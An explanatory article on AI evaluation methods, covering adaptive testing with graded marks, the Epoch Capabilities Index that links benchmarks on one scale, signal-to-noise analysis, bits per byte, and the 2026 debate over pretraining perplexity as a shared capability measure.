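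An adaptive test is limited to the hard items already in its pool. On GPQA Diamond, it could skip the 131 or more questions that all six leading models in OpenAI's table solved, but that would leave at most about 67 to tell those models apart. Items that no earlier model solved all get about the same estimated difficulty, so the test can't choose sensibly among them when a stronger model arrives. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly with results from newer models.

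The experiment also covers an unusually wide range of ability, since each run starts with a model that can do almost nothing. It doesn't show that adaptive testing would separate two finished top models of similar ability.

### Adaptive tests with graded marks

Many tasks, such as summarising a report, have no single right answer and get a mark on a continuous scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such marks in January 2026. They kept the logistic curve for the expected mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, and added a number k for how much marks vary around it:

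variance of a mark = k × expected mark × (1 − expected mark)

Right-or-wrong marking has a k of 1. In the earlier writing benchmark example, a model averaged 80 out of 100 and its marks typically varied by 10 points, whereas the right-or-wrong formula gives 40. So k is 1/16, and one graded mark provides as much information as 16 right-or-wrong results.

Balkır and colleagues also wrote a program that decides which model to test next. Every model first answers a few items. The program then ranks the models and looks for neighbours whose order is still uncertain:

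chance that A is better than B = Φ( (ability of A − ability of B) / √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) )

Here Φ converts a gap, measured in standard errors, into a probability. The program gives the next item to a model in one of the uncertain pairs, preferring models that are cheap to run. It stops when every neighbouring pair meets a chosen confidence level or the budget runs out, and it can report any pairs still below that level as ties. This concentrates testing on close pairs instead of measuring every model equally precisely.

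The researchers tested 21 finished models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family on five datasets, covering summaries, translation, question answering and finding personal details in text. They repeatedly set aside four models and used the other 17 to estimate item difficulty. The program then ranked the four using 2% of the items. Its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full-dataset rankings, compared with 0.62 for random sampling of the same number of items. Four models form six pairs, so the program got about 0.75 pairs wrong per ranking and random sampling about 1.1. When the program ordered a pair with confidence, the order was right 99% of the time.

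The 98% saving does not account for the cost of running the 17 other models on every item. According to Balkır and colleagues, a tester recovers that cost after evaluating about 70 models on a dataset.

They tried to reproduce the full dataset's ranking, so their method saves money but doesn't separate models that the full dataset can't separate. They left out one marking method for summaries of government reports because all the models scored within 0.02 of each other on it, so there was no meaningful ranking to recover.

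### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A tester can also combine an old benchmark with a newer, harder one that already exists. The index from Epoch AI that rates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 and 164 is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which fits one formula to many models and benchmarks at once:

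score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This applies the two-parameter item curve to whole benchmarks, so each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope.

Models that have taken two benchmarks link them. The scores below come from Epoch AI. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME, and the capabilities assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and that GSM8K has a difficulty of 0:

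| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | not listed | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | not listed | 87% | 6.8 |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 share no benchmark in this table, but GPT-4o mini has scores on both GSM8K, which it shares with Llama 2 7B, and the mock AIME, which it shares with GPT-5. Its 91% on GSM8K puts its capability at 2.3, and its 7% on the mock AIME puts that test's difficulty 2.6 units above its capability, at 4.9. GPT-5's 87% on the mock AIME then puts its capability at 6.8, and its 25% on FrontierMath puts that benchmark's difficulty at 7.9. The same method can extend the scale as harder tests appear.

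Linking two tests through a single model isn't reliable, especially when that model scores near the ceiling on one and near the floor on the other. An early version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. If it had been the only link, the mock AIME's estimated difficulty would have been 7.0 and GPT-5's estimated capability would have been 8.9. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and leaving out models with fewer than four scores. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks.

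They still think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks

The slope shows how wide a range of models a benchmark can compare. In Ho and colleagues' units, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, the number of years the best score takes to rise from 10% to 90% is about 8 divided by the slope, or two years for a slope of 4 and four years for a slope of 2.

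The steeper benchmark saturates sooner, but until then it separates models of similar capability better. Two models 0.2 units apart, about the range of the ten best models in late 2025, would differ by 20 points in the middle of the steeper benchmark and by 10 in the middle of the shallower one. A benchmark with a wide spread of item difficulty has a shallow slope, so this is the same trade-off as before.

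Combining benchmarks of different difficulty into one index measures a wide range of capability precisely if each benchmark's scores rise steeply with capability. When two models tie at 95% on an easy benchmark, their estimated capabilities depend mainly on their scores on harder ones. But the index can't separate models that tie on every benchmark.

### What one number hides

The index is not very precise at the top. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are about as uncertain, their two-point difference doesn't show which is more capable.

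Using a single capability value for each model also assumes that a better model is better at everything. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The researchers call this weak evidence that developers specialise. They also cite an analysis that found two main patterns in benchmark scores. The first is general capability, and the second, common in Claude models, is a tendency to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

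A specialised model can have a low overall index even if it is excellent in its own field. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering help with this, but Epoch AI says a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field to get an index for it.

The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give that material about twice the weight without adding any evidence.

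Epoch AI treats the index's scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. If Lewis is right, the index can still rank models, but a 10-point lead may reflect a different gap in capability at different points on the scale.

### Measuring signal and noise

Developers often compare small models to decide how to train a large one. They might train two small models on different collections of text, see which scores higher, and train the large model on the collection that produced the higher score. This works only if the benchmark shows a difference that persists at the larger size.

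Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are good for such decisions, using 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They defined:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints / their average

Suppose a group of models scores between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and one model's score typically varies by 0.5 points between its last checkpoints. Dividing the 10-point range and the 0.5-point variation by the average gives a signal of 0.22 and noise of 0.011, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

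The researchers compared models trained on 25 collections of text and counted how often small models put two collections in the same order as models with about a billion parameters did. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores between models relative to how much each model's score fluctuates. Signal or noise alone predicted agreement poorly, because a spread of scores separates models reliably only if it is large compared with the fluctuations.

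The signal-to-noise ratio has some limitations. Signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one very bad model can raise it without helping to separate the others. Noise includes score changes between checkpoints, but not the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

### Dropping noisy subjects

Heineman and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio to shorten benchmarks. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. A set of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised the agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. On a computer-generated benchmark, using six subtasks raised agreement by 5 points.

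They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of that size would share about seven subjects on average. Dropping 41 subjects also changes what the test covers, and a user may care about a noisy subject.

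### Measuring how close a model came

Right-or-wrong marking throws away information about near misses. Heineman and colleagues tried replacing it with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / number of bytes in the answer

The correct answer "42" takes up two bytes. A model that gives it a probability of 1/4 gets 1 bit per byte, and one that gives it 1/16 gets 2, where lower is better. Both models might give another answer a higher probability and score zero on the question, but their bits per byte would still differ.

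The last two columns show how often models with 150 million and a billion parameters put two collections of text in the same order:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Same order, usual score | Same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
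| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing. With the usual score, GSM8K predicted the better collection no better than chance. Bits per byte avoids this floor effect. However, the researchers appear to have used the same measure for both the small and large models, so the higher agreement shows that bits per byte ranks models more consistently. It does not show that bits per byte predicts which models will solve more problems.

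### Perplexity and its critics

Perplexity applies the same idea to ordinary text. It measures how well a model predicts each next token, a short piece of text:

log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better.

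In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI published values for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major new results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The measure therefore still showed large differences between new models when many benchmarks no longer did.

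In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out some objections. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Two finished models can therefore have almost the same loss and very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures from Kaplan's article, where the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

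| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Ranking the finished models' capability by loss would therefore wrongly place GPT-4.5 above o3.

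Kaplan also objects that a developer can change a model's loss by training it differently or reformatting the test text. Comparing companies is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. As oaoage notes, outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently and that OpenAI's test set is small.

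With open-weight models, an outsider can avoid some of these problems by running every model on the same new text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, did this for the base versions of 19 reasoning models, from before their later training. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' Epoch index. But at the same perplexity, the index was 6.9 points higher for each later year of release. Using ordinary web text instead of code made little difference.

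Perplexity may also saturate eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the limit is.

### What works on finished models

Someone choosing between today's leading models can use the Epoch index, which already covers them. It is most useful for comparing models that are tied on an old benchmark but have also been tested on harder ones. Adaptive testing with graded marks has also worked on finished models, though its benefit was that it took less testing to produce a ranking that the full dataset could already provide.

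The evidence for Fluid Benchmarking comes only from models in training. The evidence for dropping noisy subjects and for bits per byte also comes from models in training, plus some base models that had finished pretraining. A tester could in principle use adaptive selection on finished frontier models, but would need item-level results from models about as strong as those under test, and enough items that some of the tested models still get wrong.

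Bits per byte and perplexity are harder to apply to top models. Outsiders usually can't see the probabilities that a closed model assigns to a given text. A finished model may reason at length before it answers, and it can word a correct answer in many ways. The probability of one reference answer therefore poorly predicts whether the model will solve the problem.
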